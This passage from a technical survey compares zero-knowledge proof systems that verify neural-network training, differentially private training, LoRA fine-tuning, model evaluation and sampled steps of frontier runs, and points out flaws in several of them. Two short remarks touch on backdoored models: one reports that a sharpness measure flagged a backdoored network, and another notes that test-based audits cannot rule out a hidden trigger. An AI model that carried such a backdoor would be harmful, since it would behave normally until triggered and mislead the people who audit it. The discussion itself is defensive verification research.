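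Both systems prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, but only Kaizen's proof also covers all the earlier steps. zkDL's verifier has to receive and check data for every stack. One pass over the training data takes three full stacks of 1,000 steps and a shorter fourth, which together require about 10 times as much data as Kaizen's proof. A run of 100,000 steps fills 100 stacks, whose weight commitments, at 4.8 megabytes per stack, are about 300 times the size of Kaizen's proof. Recursion saves the verifier little in a short run, because even 16 megabytes is easy to send.

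### Proofs of differentially private training

Some trainers have to prove how they protected the people in their data. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence the finished model. At each training step, the usual method, DP-SGD, shortens, or clips, every example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to their average. With a maximum length of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

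A dishonest trainer has a reason to skip the noise, because noise usually makes the model less accurate. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) is a zero-knowledge protocol that certifies the privacy guarantee of a whole training run. It is interactive, so the auditor has to stay online throughout. Liang and colleagues put its running time at 100 hours each for the prover and the auditor, on a 41,000-weight logistic regression that used features extracted from CIFAR-10 images.

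*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) combines GKR with recursion, as Kaizen does. Each training step has its own proof, and the proofs merge into a certificate of about 4 kilobytes that takes a few milliseconds to check. In federated learning, where many parties train a shared model on their own data, a coordinator could use the certificate to reject a participant's update before adding it to the model. Although Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that Confidential-DPproof could miss a violation in an intermediate step, that protocol also checks the sampling, clipping and noise at every step. It lacks a separate certificate for each step, which would show where a run went wrong.

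The tests ran on a single core of a laptop processor, with 20 batches of 32 images:

| Network | Weights | Proving time | Time per image | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected layers | 101,770 | 53 s | 0.08 s | 0.4 GB |
| Small convolutional network | 421,642 | 218 s | 0.34 s | 0.8 GB |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 86 min | 8.1 s | 4.3 GB |

Across runs of different lengths, ResNet-18 took up to 8.5 seconds per image. Xia and colleagues name memory as VeriDP's main limit. Clipping helps to explain this, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each example, while ordinary training needs only the batch average. For ResNet-18 and a batch of 32 images, those gradients contain 358 million numbers, which take up 2.9 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. A model with a billion weights would need 256 gigabytes for the same batch.

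VeriDP took far less than Kaizen's 55 seconds per image, with a slightly larger model and only one core, but two features of the implementation make this comparison misleading.

The written protocol requires a proof that the gradients are correct, but the implementation generates only four proofs per batch, for clipping, averaging, noise addition and the weight update. The forward and backward passes appear in the timings under "others", together with logging. The proving measurements therefore seem to leave out these passes, which make up most of Kaizen's GKR proof.

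Second, the default field has only 61 bits, well short of the roughly 128 that a published proof needs. Abdolmaleki and colleagues offer an optional 256-bit field and acknowledge that the smaller one may not be secure enough for every use. They mention both sizes when describing their experiments. The larger field would take four times as much memory per number and make arithmetic much slower.

The noise takes under 4 per cent of the proving time for ResNet-18. The circuit turns uniform random numbers into Gaussian noise with the Box–Muller method, which needs a logarithm, a square root, a sine and a cosine. It approximates the logarithm with a polynomial of degree 5 and looks up the sine and cosine in a table of 256 angles. The privacy guarantee depends on the noise being very close to truly Gaussian, but a polynomial of such low degree approximates the logarithm poorly near zero, where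 the rare large noise values come from.

The random seed is another weak point. The trainer picks a secret number, commits to it and combines it with a hash of the commitment, the dataset and the step number. This stops the trainer from changing the seed later, but the trainer could still try many secret numbers in private and commit to the one that gives the most convenient noise. Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment before training starts and mixing in public randomness from an outside source.

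### Where Kaizen becomes impractical

Proving time limits Kaizen before verification does. Training VGG-11 from scratch might take 50 passes over CIFAR-10, which would take about 39,000 machine-hours to prove, or four and a half years in sequence. With tree-shaped recursion, a hundred machines could finish in a little over two weeks, if merging the proofs adds little work. A company might accept that for an important model, but VGG-11 is a small network and CIFAR-10 is a small dataset.

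Later work has reduced the time per step. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursive sumcheck proofs to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and reuse the same weights at each position, and uses lookups for the nonlinear functions. Proving took 70.1 seconds per step for a text model with 12 million weights, 8.5 times faster than the paper's own recursive baseline, and the proof was 165 kilobytes. At that rate, 3,125 steps would take two and a half days. The model and data are too different from Kaizen's to show how much of the gain over Kaizen comes from the proof system.

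Neither Kaizen nor SUMMER is practical for large models. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a billion weights would take 25 hours per step at Kaizen's rate and 97 minutes at SUMMER's. A run of 10,000 steps would then need about 28 machine-years with Kaizen and almost two with SUMMER, provided the machines had enough memory. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Large-Scale Deployment* (Abbaszadeh, 2025), a talk abstract from the year after Kaizen appeared, states that high overhead still limited practical uses of succinct zero-knowledge proofs to relatively small computations.

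## VeriLoRA and the proof of fine-tuning steps for large language models

At Kaizen's rate, proving one training step of a model with a billion weights would take about 25 hours. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports proving single steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights in two to four minutes each. These are fine-tuning steps, which adapt a finished model to a particular task, and they leave nearly all of its weights unchanged.

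### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains only an adapter, which consists of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then uses W′ = W + BA. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W.

In the small layer from the first section, W has rows (2, 1) and (1, −1). Take an adapter of rank 1 with A = (1, 0) and B a column of two zeros, so that W′ starts equal to W. The gradient for W′ has rows (5, 5) and (4, 2), as before. Multiplying it by the transpose of A gives the gradient for B, which is (5, 4). The gradient for A is zero because B is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, B becomes (−0.5, −0.4), and W′ has rows (1.5, 1) and (0.6, −1). The first column is the same as after the full training step, but the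 second is unchanged because with this A the adapter can change only the first column.

VeriLoRA puts an adapter on one matrix in each layer, the attention value matrix. At rank 8, a 7-billion-weight model with 32 layers would have 2.1 million trainable weights.

Freezing the rest saves less computation than one would expect from that number. The error signal must still pass back through the frozen matrices to reach the adapters in lower layers, so most of the model still needs two of the three matrix products in a training step. ZkAudit could skip the backward pass for frozen layers only where no layer below them had trainable weights.

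The larger saving is in commitments. The trainer commits to the frozen weights once and reuses that commitment at every step, while the new values of A and B are small enough to commit to each time.

### What VeriLoRA takes from zkLLM

A VeriLoRA proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of A and B. Like zkDL, it uses sumcheck for the matrix products and a Hyrax-style commitment scheme. For the nonlinear operations, it builds on *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), a prover for language-model inference that introduced the techniques tlookup and zkAttn.

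tlookup is a version of the LogUp method from the first section, arranged for large blocks of numbers. The prover computes a fraction for each looked-up value, and no fraction depends on another, so a GPU can compute millions of them at once. VeriLoRA uses these lookups for the activation function SwiGLU and, with a second table, for its derivative in the backward pass.

zkAttn handles attention, in which every token gets a score for its relevance to every other token. Softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to average the tokens' values. Softmax normally requires exponentials and a division. zkAttn avoids the division by shifting the scores first. Suppose two scores have the exponentials 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.5. The prover subtracts the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.405, from both scores. The exponentials of the shifted scores are 0.333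 and 0.667, which are already the right proportions.

The exponentials would still need an enormous table, so the prover splits each shifted score into digits. For example, e^−3.7 is e^−3 times e^−0.7, or 0.0498 × 0.4966 = 0.0247, so two tables of ten rows can replace one of a hundred. VeriLoRA uses five digits with tables of 65,536 rows each, whereas a single table for the same range would need 2^80 rows.

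VeriLoRA also uses lookups for transposes and elementwise matrix products. Sumcheck could handle both without a lookup table, so some of the prover's lookup work is probably avoidable. For a transpose, the verifier would only have to swap the coordinates, because the transposed matrix's multilinear extension at (x, y) equals the original's at (y, x).

zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens on one A100 GPU. Later runs of its public code differ widely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model. Xia and colleagues measured 47.8 seconds for one layer at 2,048 tokens, which comes to about 25 minutes for all 32 layers of a model that size. They used a refactored release of the code and a different version of the A100. They also found that this release does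 not tie the values of the weights to the claim it proves, so a proof still verifies after someone has altered the weights.

Inference provers have become much faster since zkLLM. *Sable* (2026), which works in a small field, proved a prompt of about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds. That is 23 milliseconds per token, compared with 390 milliseconds for zkLLM's 13-billion-weight model. The tests used different GPUs, and Sable does not prove the backward pass, but the result suggests that a fine-tuning prover built on newer methods could be much faster than VeriLoRA.

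### Where the written protocol falls short of real training

VeriLoRA's protocol samples a batch at every step but does not prove that the batch came from a committed dataset or that the trainer could not choose it. It uses plain gradient descent, while fine-tuning usually uses a form of Adam.

The softmax protocol also lacks a check that the proportions in each row add up to 1. The three checks that Liao and colleagues list confirm only the digits, the exponentials and their product. A trainer could therefore use a shift of zero in the example above and get 0.5 and 1, which would scale up the whole row. Checking the sum of each row would prevent this with little extra work.

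The formula for the backward pass also appears incomplete. In these models, each layer adds its attention output to a running total, passes that total through a feed-forward network, and adds the network's output to the total. An error signal can therefore reach the attention output directly or through the network. The paper's formula has no term for the direct route.

These may be errors in the description that are not in the code. They matter because the verifier would still accept a proof of the wrong gradient.

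### Two sets of measurements

Liao and colleagues tested six models on an 80 GB A100 GPU, using one training example per step. Proving a step took from 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 249 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter OPT. Checking the proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds.

The commitment took another 156 to 554 seconds. The final paper says that it covers the model's weights, so it would be made only once. The preprint, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives the same times but says they cover intermediate computations, which change at every step. The final paper's description is more plausible because, in the formal protocol, the prover commits to the base model's weights before proving anything. If the preprint were right, each step would take 278 seconds instead of 122 for the 3-billion-weight model, and 803 instead of 249 for the 13-billion-weight OPT.

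Liao and colleagues say that proving a fine-tuning step is about three orders of magnitude slower than running it without a proof, but their timings show a smaller factor. For the 3-billion-weight model, the step took 0.89 seconds without a proof, and proving it took 137 times as long. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, the step took 1.12 seconds, and proving it took between about 110 and 220 times as long.

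Xia and colleagues later ran VeriLoRA at several input lengths, also on an 80-gigabyte A100. Taotao Wang co-wrote both papers, so this is not a fully independent test. It gives much higher ratios:

| LLaMA-2-7B | 64 tokens | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 38 s | 76 s | 253 s |
| Ratio to the plain step | 5,000 | 9,000 | 11,100 |
| Plain step implied by the ratio | 7.6 ms | 8.5 ms | 23 ms |
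| Verification time | 11.6 s | 17.7 s | 39.7 s |
| Peak GPU memory | 13.6 GB | 18.5 GB | 39.9 GB |

The ratios differ mainly because the plain steps differ in length. The steps implied here are about 50 to 150 times shorter than the 1.12 seconds that Liao and colleagues measured, and they are too short for a whole model. Passing 2,048 tokens forwards and backwards through 7 billion weights takes about 27 trillion multiplications, even without gradients for the frozen weights. An A100 needs at least 0.18 seconds for that at its theoretical peak speed, so a plain step of 23 milliseconds fits a single layer much better.

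The proving times may also cover only one layer, although Xia and colleagues describe them as times for complete steps. In their one-layer test of zkLLM, opening commitments took about 12 seconds, almost exactly as long as VeriLoRA took to open its fixed weights. It would also be odd for VeriLoRA to prove both passes through the whole model in 253 seconds when zkLLM, on which it builds, took 25 minutes for the forward pass alone.

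If both the proof and the plain step cover one layer, the ratios of 5,000 to 11,000 are right, but a complete step takes 32 times as long to prove as the table shows, or 20 minutes at 64 tokens and two and a quarter hours at 2,048. If only the plain step covers one layer, the proving times are right for a complete step and the ratio falls to between 160 and 350, not far from what Liao and colleagues' timings give.

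### Fixed weights and growing intermediate values

The breakdown by Xia and colleagues shows how much a trainer gains from keeping the weights fixed. The times are in seconds, calculated in part from the percentages they report:

| | 7 billion, 64 tokens | 7 billion, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion, 64 tokens | 13 billion, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the fixed weights | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
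| Opening intermediate values | 6.2 | 54.6 | 6.7 | 67.7 |
| Generating the witness | 1.4 | 40 | 2.0 | 61 |
| Lookups, sumchecks and the rest | 19 | 146 | 24 | 185 |
| Total | 38 | 253 | 45 | 327 |

The prover commits to the frozen weights only once, but each step still ends with claims about their values at new random points, and the prover has to open the commitment at those points. The work this takes depends on the size of the matrices, not on how many tokens pass through them.

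The number of intermediate values grows with the length of the input, and the number of attention scores grows fastest because there is one for every pair of tokens. Each layer of LLaMA-2-7B has 32 attention heads, each with its own set of scores, so a layer has 131,072 scores at 64 tokens and 134 million at 2,048 tokens. With five digits per score, softmax alone needs 671 million lookups for one layer at 2,048 tokens.

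Since the weights never change, a prover could collect the claims about them over many steps, merge them with random coefficients and open each matrix once at the end, as Xia and colleagues suggest. In their measurements, the fixed weights account for 30 per cent of the proving time at 64 tokens but less than 5 per cent at 2,048, so the gain would be small for long inputs.

Proving time per token still falls as inputs get longer, from 0.59 seconds at 64 tokens to 0.12 at 2,048, so a trainer with many short examples could save time by packing several into one sequence.

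GPU memory limits the model size and input length that VeriLoRA can handle. VeriLoRA processes the layers one at a time, which keeps peak memory far below the 2.9 terabytes that a step of the 7-billion-weight model allocates in total. The 13-billion-weight model at 2,048 tokens still needed 45 gigabytes as measured by the prover and 56 as measured by external monitoring, so it ran on an 80-gigabyte A100 but would not fit on the 40-gigabyte version. Extrapolating a curve through the three measured input lengths gives about 80 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens for the smaller model and 110 for the larger one. On a single 80-gigabyte A100, the longest input VeriLoRA can handle is therefore probably around 4,000 tokens for the 7-billion-weight model, and shorter for the 13-billion-weight model.

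### Proving a run of 1,000 steps

At 253 seconds per step, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps takes about 70 hours to prove on one GPU. The one-off commitment adds four minutes. If the measured time covers only one of the 32 layers, proving the same run takes 94 days.

Each of these steps uses one sequence of 2,048 tokens, so the whole run covers about 2 million tokens. With batches of 16 sequences, the 70 hours would become roughly 47 days.

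The trainer can spread the proving over many GPUs more easily than with zkDL or Kaizen, because only the adapter changes between steps. At rank 8 and two bytes per weight, the adapters from all 1,000 steps take up about 4 gigabytes. A hundred GPUs, each with a copy of the base model, could prove the run in about 42 minutes.

VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for every step and does not merge them. In tests by Xia and colleagues, verification took 14 to 31 per cent as long as proving. At 39.7 seconds per step, the verifier would need 11 hours to check the run, probably far longer than the fine-tuning took.

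*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by folding the proofs of all the steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes under 200 milliseconds to check. The system also covers much of what VeriLoRA leaves out. It commits to the dataset along with its sources and licences, proves that each batch was drawn by the declared rule, and supports AdamW, a common version of Adam. The approximations in its proof-friendly arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent.

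Xia and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for adapters of rank 8 and 16 at 2,048 tokens, which would be 8 to 15 times faster than VeriLoRA. They list the hardware as two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs and the model's size as not reported. If the model had one billion weights, its size alone could account for most of the difference. Without the model's size, the figures cannot give a prover overhead or show that the system would work at 7 billion weights.

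### What full-parameter training would add

Ordinary training changes every weight, so the prover would have to commit to the weights again at each step instead of just once. Liao and colleagues report that committing to the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 takes 232 seconds. Doing so for 1,000 steps would take 64 hours, nearly as long as generating all 1,000 LoRA proofs at 253 seconds each. Adam also keeps two running averages, each as large as the model, and committing to them too would bring the total to 193 hours.

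Full fine-tuning would also require the third matrix product, along with a gradient, for every matrix in the model. At each step, the trainer would have to round almost 7 billion updated weights and prove the rounding with lookups. To prove steps in parallel, the trainer would have to store 13 terabytes of weights for the 1,000 steps instead of 4 gigabytes of adapters, not counting the averages.

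## Proving a result of training instead of its steps

Every system so far proves training one step at a time, so the prover's work grows with the length of the run. A prover can avoid this by proving something about the finished model alone. That work is the same whether training took ten steps or ten million, but the proof does not show how the trainer arrived at the weights.

### Closeness to the optimum

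Training searches for weights that make a loss function small. For some models, such as logistic regression, the loss is convex, meaning its graph is a single bowl. Adding a common term called regularisation gives the bowl exactly one lowest point. That point depends only on the data and the loss function, so Tan and colleagues prove that the committed weights w lie within a small distance ε of the optimum w\*, a property they call optimum vicinity.

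Nobody can usually compute w\* exactly, so the proof uses the gradient instead. The gradient is zero at the bottom of the bowl. Regularisation adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which makes the bowl curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction. At a distance d from the bottom, the gradient therefore has a length of at least λd, and a short gradient means that the bottom is near:

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

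For example, a model with one weight, the loss ½(w − 3)² + ¼w² and λ = 0.5 has the gradient 1.5w − 3, so the optimum is 2. If the trainer stops at 2.1, the gradient is 0.15 and the bound is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, while the true distance is 0.1. The bound is loose because it leaves out the curvature from the data, but the verifier can check it without knowing the optimum.

The prover only has to prove one gradient, computed over the whole dataset at the final weights. Rounding errors could make the computed gradient shorter than the true one, so the proof tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. It also bounds the sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability, above and below with connected line segments. Rounding can then make the proven ε too large but never too small.

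### What the proof adds and what it costs

Tan and colleagues also wanted to prevent an attack that step-by-step proofs allow, in which the trainer tries many random seeds and keeps a convenient one. To measure its effect, they trained 1,000 logistic regression models with different seeds on each of five datasets. Depending on the dataset, 1.5 to 13.5 per cent of confident predictions (those with a probability outside 0.45 to 0.55) flipped under at least one seed. When they sampled 1,000 models within 0.01 of the optimum, no confident prediction flipped.

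The attack is weaker than the 13.5 per cent figure suggests, because no single seed flips all those predictions. It also works only if training stops well short of the optimum. In another test, 1,000 models trained on one of the same datasets all came within 0.00001 of the optimum, and models that close together can't differ on a confident prediction. The paper doesn't explain why the models in the attack differed so much more.

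The proofs ran between two cloud machines with 16 cores and 32 gigabytes of memory each:

| Dataset | Records × features | Proven ε | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 30,162 × 44 | 0.0073 | 13 min | 4 GB |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 × 51 | 0.0084 | 23 min | 12 GB |
| Heart disease | 246,013 × 121 | 0.0081 | 4.9 h | 106 GB |
| Chess, smaller sample | 524,287 × 19 | 0.0077 | 1.7 h | 139 GB |
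| Chess, larger sample | 1,048,575 × 19 | 0.0080 | 3.4 h | 203 GB |

The speed-up over a step-by-step proof depends heavily on the proof system. For 1,000 passes over the data, the step-by-step circuit was about 246 times larger than the optimum vicinity circuit when built from Boolean gates, but only 3.7 to 4.6 times larger when built from field multiplications. Because only the step-by-step circuit grows with the number of passes, the optimum vicinity circuit is smaller after about four passes with Boolean gates, but only after 220 to 270 with field multiplications. The ratios were higher for support vector machines, another convex model, at about 370 with Boolean gates and up to 16 with field multiplications.

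Tan and colleagues also estimate that Garg and colleagues' protocol would need 145 hours for 1,000 passes over a dataset about the size of the heart-disease one, or 30 times as long. This comparison is rough, because Garg and colleagues designed their protocol for short proofs and low memory use.

Training on the heart-disease data for 1,000 passes takes about 60 billion multiplications, or roughly two minutes on an ordinary processor. The proof took about 150 times as long. Communication may become a problem before computing time does. For the larger chess sample, one party sent about 2,000 times as much data as the dataset contains. The protocol is also interactive, so it convinces only the verifier who takes part.

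This proof doesn't show how the model was trained. The trainer could have used any algorithm to reach the optimum, or started from someone else's weights. This matters little for a convex model, because the training history can affect the result by at most ε. The claim still includes the committed dataset, which determines the model almost completely.

### Why this fails for deep networks

Every optimum of a deep network's loss has many copies at other weights, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. The loss usually rises between these copies.

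For example, the one-weight loss (w² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, but its gradient is also zero at 0, a local maximum. A verifier who checked only that the gradient is zero would accept 0 as a trained model. Regularisation removes this maximum once λ reaches 4, but at λ = 4 the loss becomes w⁴ + 1, whose only minimum is at 0, so the trained weight no longer reflects the data.

Mathematicians have found convex reformulations of certain neural networks, including some with two layers. Tan and colleagues did not test any of these, and they say their technique cannot apply to the networks whose training Kaizen proves.

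For deep networks, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how stable the finished model is. The prover takes a few extra training steps, each of which first pushes the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and records how sharply the loss rises at each step. When these values fluctuate widely, the model tends to perform poorly on new data.

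Proving five such steps for VGG-11 would take an estimated 89 minutes, compared with 118,671 hours for a full training run of 150 passes. Both estimates extrapolate from Kaizen's time per step. The 80,000-fold difference mostly reflects the number of steps, since proving the full run involves as much work as proving 484,375 ordinary steps, and proving the five special steps as much as proving ten.

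The measure can reveal faults that a test set misses. In one experiment, a network with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour) was as accurate on clean test images as an honestly trained one, but its score was 16 times as high. A low score doesn't guarantee a good model, because the theory shows that explosive growth in the recorded values reveals an unstable model, but not that every bad model is unstable. The verifier also has to choose a pass mark by comparing models of known quality.

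### Committing first and testing afterwards

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, makes no claim about an optimum. It proves how well a committed language model does on a test. The basic measure is the loss on a text, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The protocol has a fixed order:

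1. The auditor decides what to measure and which range of values to accept. The trainer turns the model's design and this measure into a circuit.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and commits to the result and the intermediate activations.
5. The trainer proves this forward pass with sumchecks and lookups, working back from the result to the sequences.
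6. The auditor checks the proof, and accepts if the result lies in the range.

If the trainer saw the sequences before step 2, it could train the model on them. The commitment prevents this, but the trainer knows from step 1 what kind of test to expect and can prepare for it. The auditor also needs sequences that the trainer could not have collected beforehand, and can use each set only once, because the trainer can train the next model on it.

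Liang and colleagues report these costs for sequences of 512 tokens on one 40-gigabyte A100:

| Model | Committing to the weights (once) | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1.1 billion weights | 138 s | 53 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 175 s | 59 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 171 s | 41 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 206 s | 42 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |

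Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The one-off commitment would take about half an hour at the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights.

These times cover the model's main operators, not an end-to-end proof. Liang and colleagues timed the operators separately, on synthetic numbers in tensors of the right size, and added up the times. They interpolated the times for the nonlinear operators from measured curves.

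It is also unclear whether the proving times include the commitments to activations, which the trainer must repeat for every audit. OPT has about 200 million attention scores at this length. Committing to one number per score would take another 27 seconds at the rate for weights, and the softmax protocol needs several.

Softmax takes 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time, which explains why the largest of the four models is not the slowest. OPT has 32 attention heads per layer and Qwen2.5 has 12, so OPT has many more attention scores to prove. At 2,048 tokens there would be 16 times as many scores, and the proof for OPT would probably take more than ten minutes.

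An A100 needs at least 4 milliseconds to run OPT on 512 tokens, so proving takes up to about 13,000 times as long as the forward pass. This is still very little time compared with a training run, but proving time grows with the amount of text tested. A sequence of 512 tokens is only about a page, and the loss varies from page to page, so an audit needs many sequences. An audit with 100 sequences would take 1.6 hours for OPT and 3.6 hours for the 13-billion-weight model.

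### What the auditor can conclude

By changing the sequences and the last part of the circuit, an auditor can test several kinds of claim:

| Claim | Sequences | Value the trainer proves |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts medical text well | New medical text | Loss |
| Fine-tuning improved the model | New text from the target field | Losses of the new model and a committed earlier one |
| The model can do a certain task | Questions with known answers | Loss on the answers |
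| The model treats two groups alike | Comparable texts about each group | Difference between the two losses |
| The model has memorised a text | That text | Its loss, which is low if the claim is true |

Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who accepted only losses below 1.1 could tell the further-trained model from the original. A claim about a task covers only how the model scores answers that the auditor supplies, so a high probability for the right answer doesn't show that the model would complete a long task on its own.

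Other claims are out of reach:

- **Which data the trainer used.** The training data are not part of what the trainer proves, so a model trained on pirated books can pass as easily as one trained on licensed books. A low loss on one text suggests that the model saw it, but a high loss does not show that it didn't.
- **How much compute the trainer spent.** A long training run and a cheap imitation of an existing model can reach the same loss. Declared compute needs a different kind of proof, which has to look at the run itself.
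- **That no other training took place.** The commitment fixes one set of weights. The trainer may have trained other models in secret, or may train this one further after the audit and deploy the result.

Nor can the test rule out a backdoor, since a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally on sequences that lack it.

The name "proof of training" is misleading for zkLLMPoT, because a company that had downloaded or stolen a model could produce a valid proof without having trained anything. "Proof of evaluation" would be more accurate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they prove a different statement from Garg and colleagues, who defined "proof of training" as a claim about the procedure and the data, and they warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of provenance. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for decision-tree models, still uses Garg and colleagues' definition. Xia and colleagues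 list zkLLMPoT as a training audit, separately from proofs of training steps.

zkLLMPoT's prover reuses the GPU code of zkLLM, which proves inference. At 13 billion weights, zkLLM took about six times as long as zkLLMPoT, for four times as many tokens. Most of zkLLMPoT's advantage over Kaizen or VeriLoRA therefore comes from not proving the training steps, rather than from a faster proof method.

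A proof of the steps, by contrast, can show that the trainer respected a quota for each data source, as Akgül and colleagues' system does, but not that the resulting model is good or fair. ZkAudit proves the training and also audits the result. For a large language model, an audit now takes minutes or hours, while a proof of the training remains impractical for anything beyond light fine-tuning.

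## Proving sampled steps of a frontier training run

The systems that prove every training step have reached networks with up to a few hundred million weights, or small adapters on larger models. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, can have hundreds of billions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) studies how governments could enforce rules on large training runs by monitoring the hardware, and judges that cryptographic proofs could not efficiently cover long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion on the same hardware.

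In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design that they expect to add only 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. The trainer publishes commitments throughout the run but proves only a small random sample of the work. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a later and more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*. The figures below come from the June version.

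Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote the overhead of 500,000 as an estimate and give no derivation. The highest overhead measured for VeriLoRA is far lower, at about 11,000.

### Committing during the run

The protocol has five stages:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed description of the training procedure. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the trainer proves one complete step on them. The auditor also commits to a secret random seed.
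2. At every step of the run, the trainer hashes six tables of numbers per layer: the layer's input and output, and four from inside its attention mechanism. The trainer publishes the results as a chain in which each entry fixes all the earlier ones.
3. Meanwhile, a device on the network hashes the messages that pass between the trainer's machines.
4. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last entry of the chain and reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the trainer has to prove.
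5. The trainer reloads the weights for those steps, runs them again on GPUs, and proves that the chosen numbers are correct and match the published hashes.

A trainer who knew the seed during the run could cheat at every position the auditor wasn't going to check. The network records guard against a trainer who invents a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor owns the network device in the stronger version of the design. In the weaker version, a network card in the trainer's own cluster keeps the records, and its firmware signs them.

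A zkVM generates the proofs by running a public checking program. The model's description is a private input, so the auditor sees only its hash. This answers another objection that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues, that such a proof would reveal the model's design. The auditor could still infer the model's number of layers and approximate size.

The program in the zkVM checks values that the GPUs supply, without repeating the training. In the small layer from the first section, the auditor might choose the top right entry of Z, which is 10. The trainer opens the weights (2, 1), the inputs (4, 2) and the result, and the program confirms that 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10.

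A zkVM would need about 1,000 processor cycles to emulate one floating-point multiply-add in software, so the design adds eight precompiles, which are dedicated circuits for the operations that training uses most. The multiply-add circuit splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, and checks the multiplication, addition and rounding on these integers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150.

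Activation functions take only about 15 constraints each. Large models usually train in BF16, a 16-bit format, so a small lookup table covers every possible input.

### Why floating-point arithmetic rules out the usual shortcuts

Sumcheck and Freivalds' check both need exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results during training. BF16 keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while FP32, the 32-bit format in which GPUs usually add up the products, keeps about seven. Because the GPU rounds after every addition, the order of the additions affects the result.

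A computer that keeps two significant digits computes (100 + 4) + 4 as 100, because it rounds 104 to 100 after each addition, but it computes 100 + (4 + 4) as 110, because it rounds 108 up.

Rounding can make Freivalds' check reject an honest product. Suppose the computer and the verifier round every result to two significant digits, A is the single row (1, 1), and B has the rows (100, 0) and (4, 4). The computer's product AB is (100, 4), since the first entry, 104, rounds to 100. With the random vector (1, 1), the verifier adds the entries of AB and gets 104, which rounds to 100. Multiplying B by the vector first gives 100 and 8, and their sum, 108, rounds to 110. The two results differ, so the check rejects the product.

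Doing the check in exact arithmetic would not help, because the computer has already rounded the product, so the verifier would compare 104 with 108. Sumcheck fails for the same reason.

The verifier cannot allow small differences either, because the elements of a finite field have no meaningful size. Modulo 101, for example, an error of 4 multiplied by a random weight of 37 becomes 47.

For a frontier run, a fixed-point proof like those of the earlier systems would cover a computation the GPUs never performed. A prover could instead convert the floating-point numbers to very large integers and multiply those exactly. Each number would then fill many elements of the zkVM's 31-bit field, and an operation would take about 121 times as much work. The prover would also have to show that the GPU had rounded the exact result correctly, and nobody has worked out how to combine that proof with Freivalds'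 check.

A protocol that Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues published in 2025 extends sumcheck to approximate computations, so a correct product with ordinary rounding errors could pass. To use it here, researchers would need a polynomial commitment that remains secure when values are only approximately right. They would also need a tight limit on the rounding error in honest training, since a trainer could hide any change smaller than that limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect such a shortcut to reduce the largest part of the prover cost by a factor of 10 to 100.

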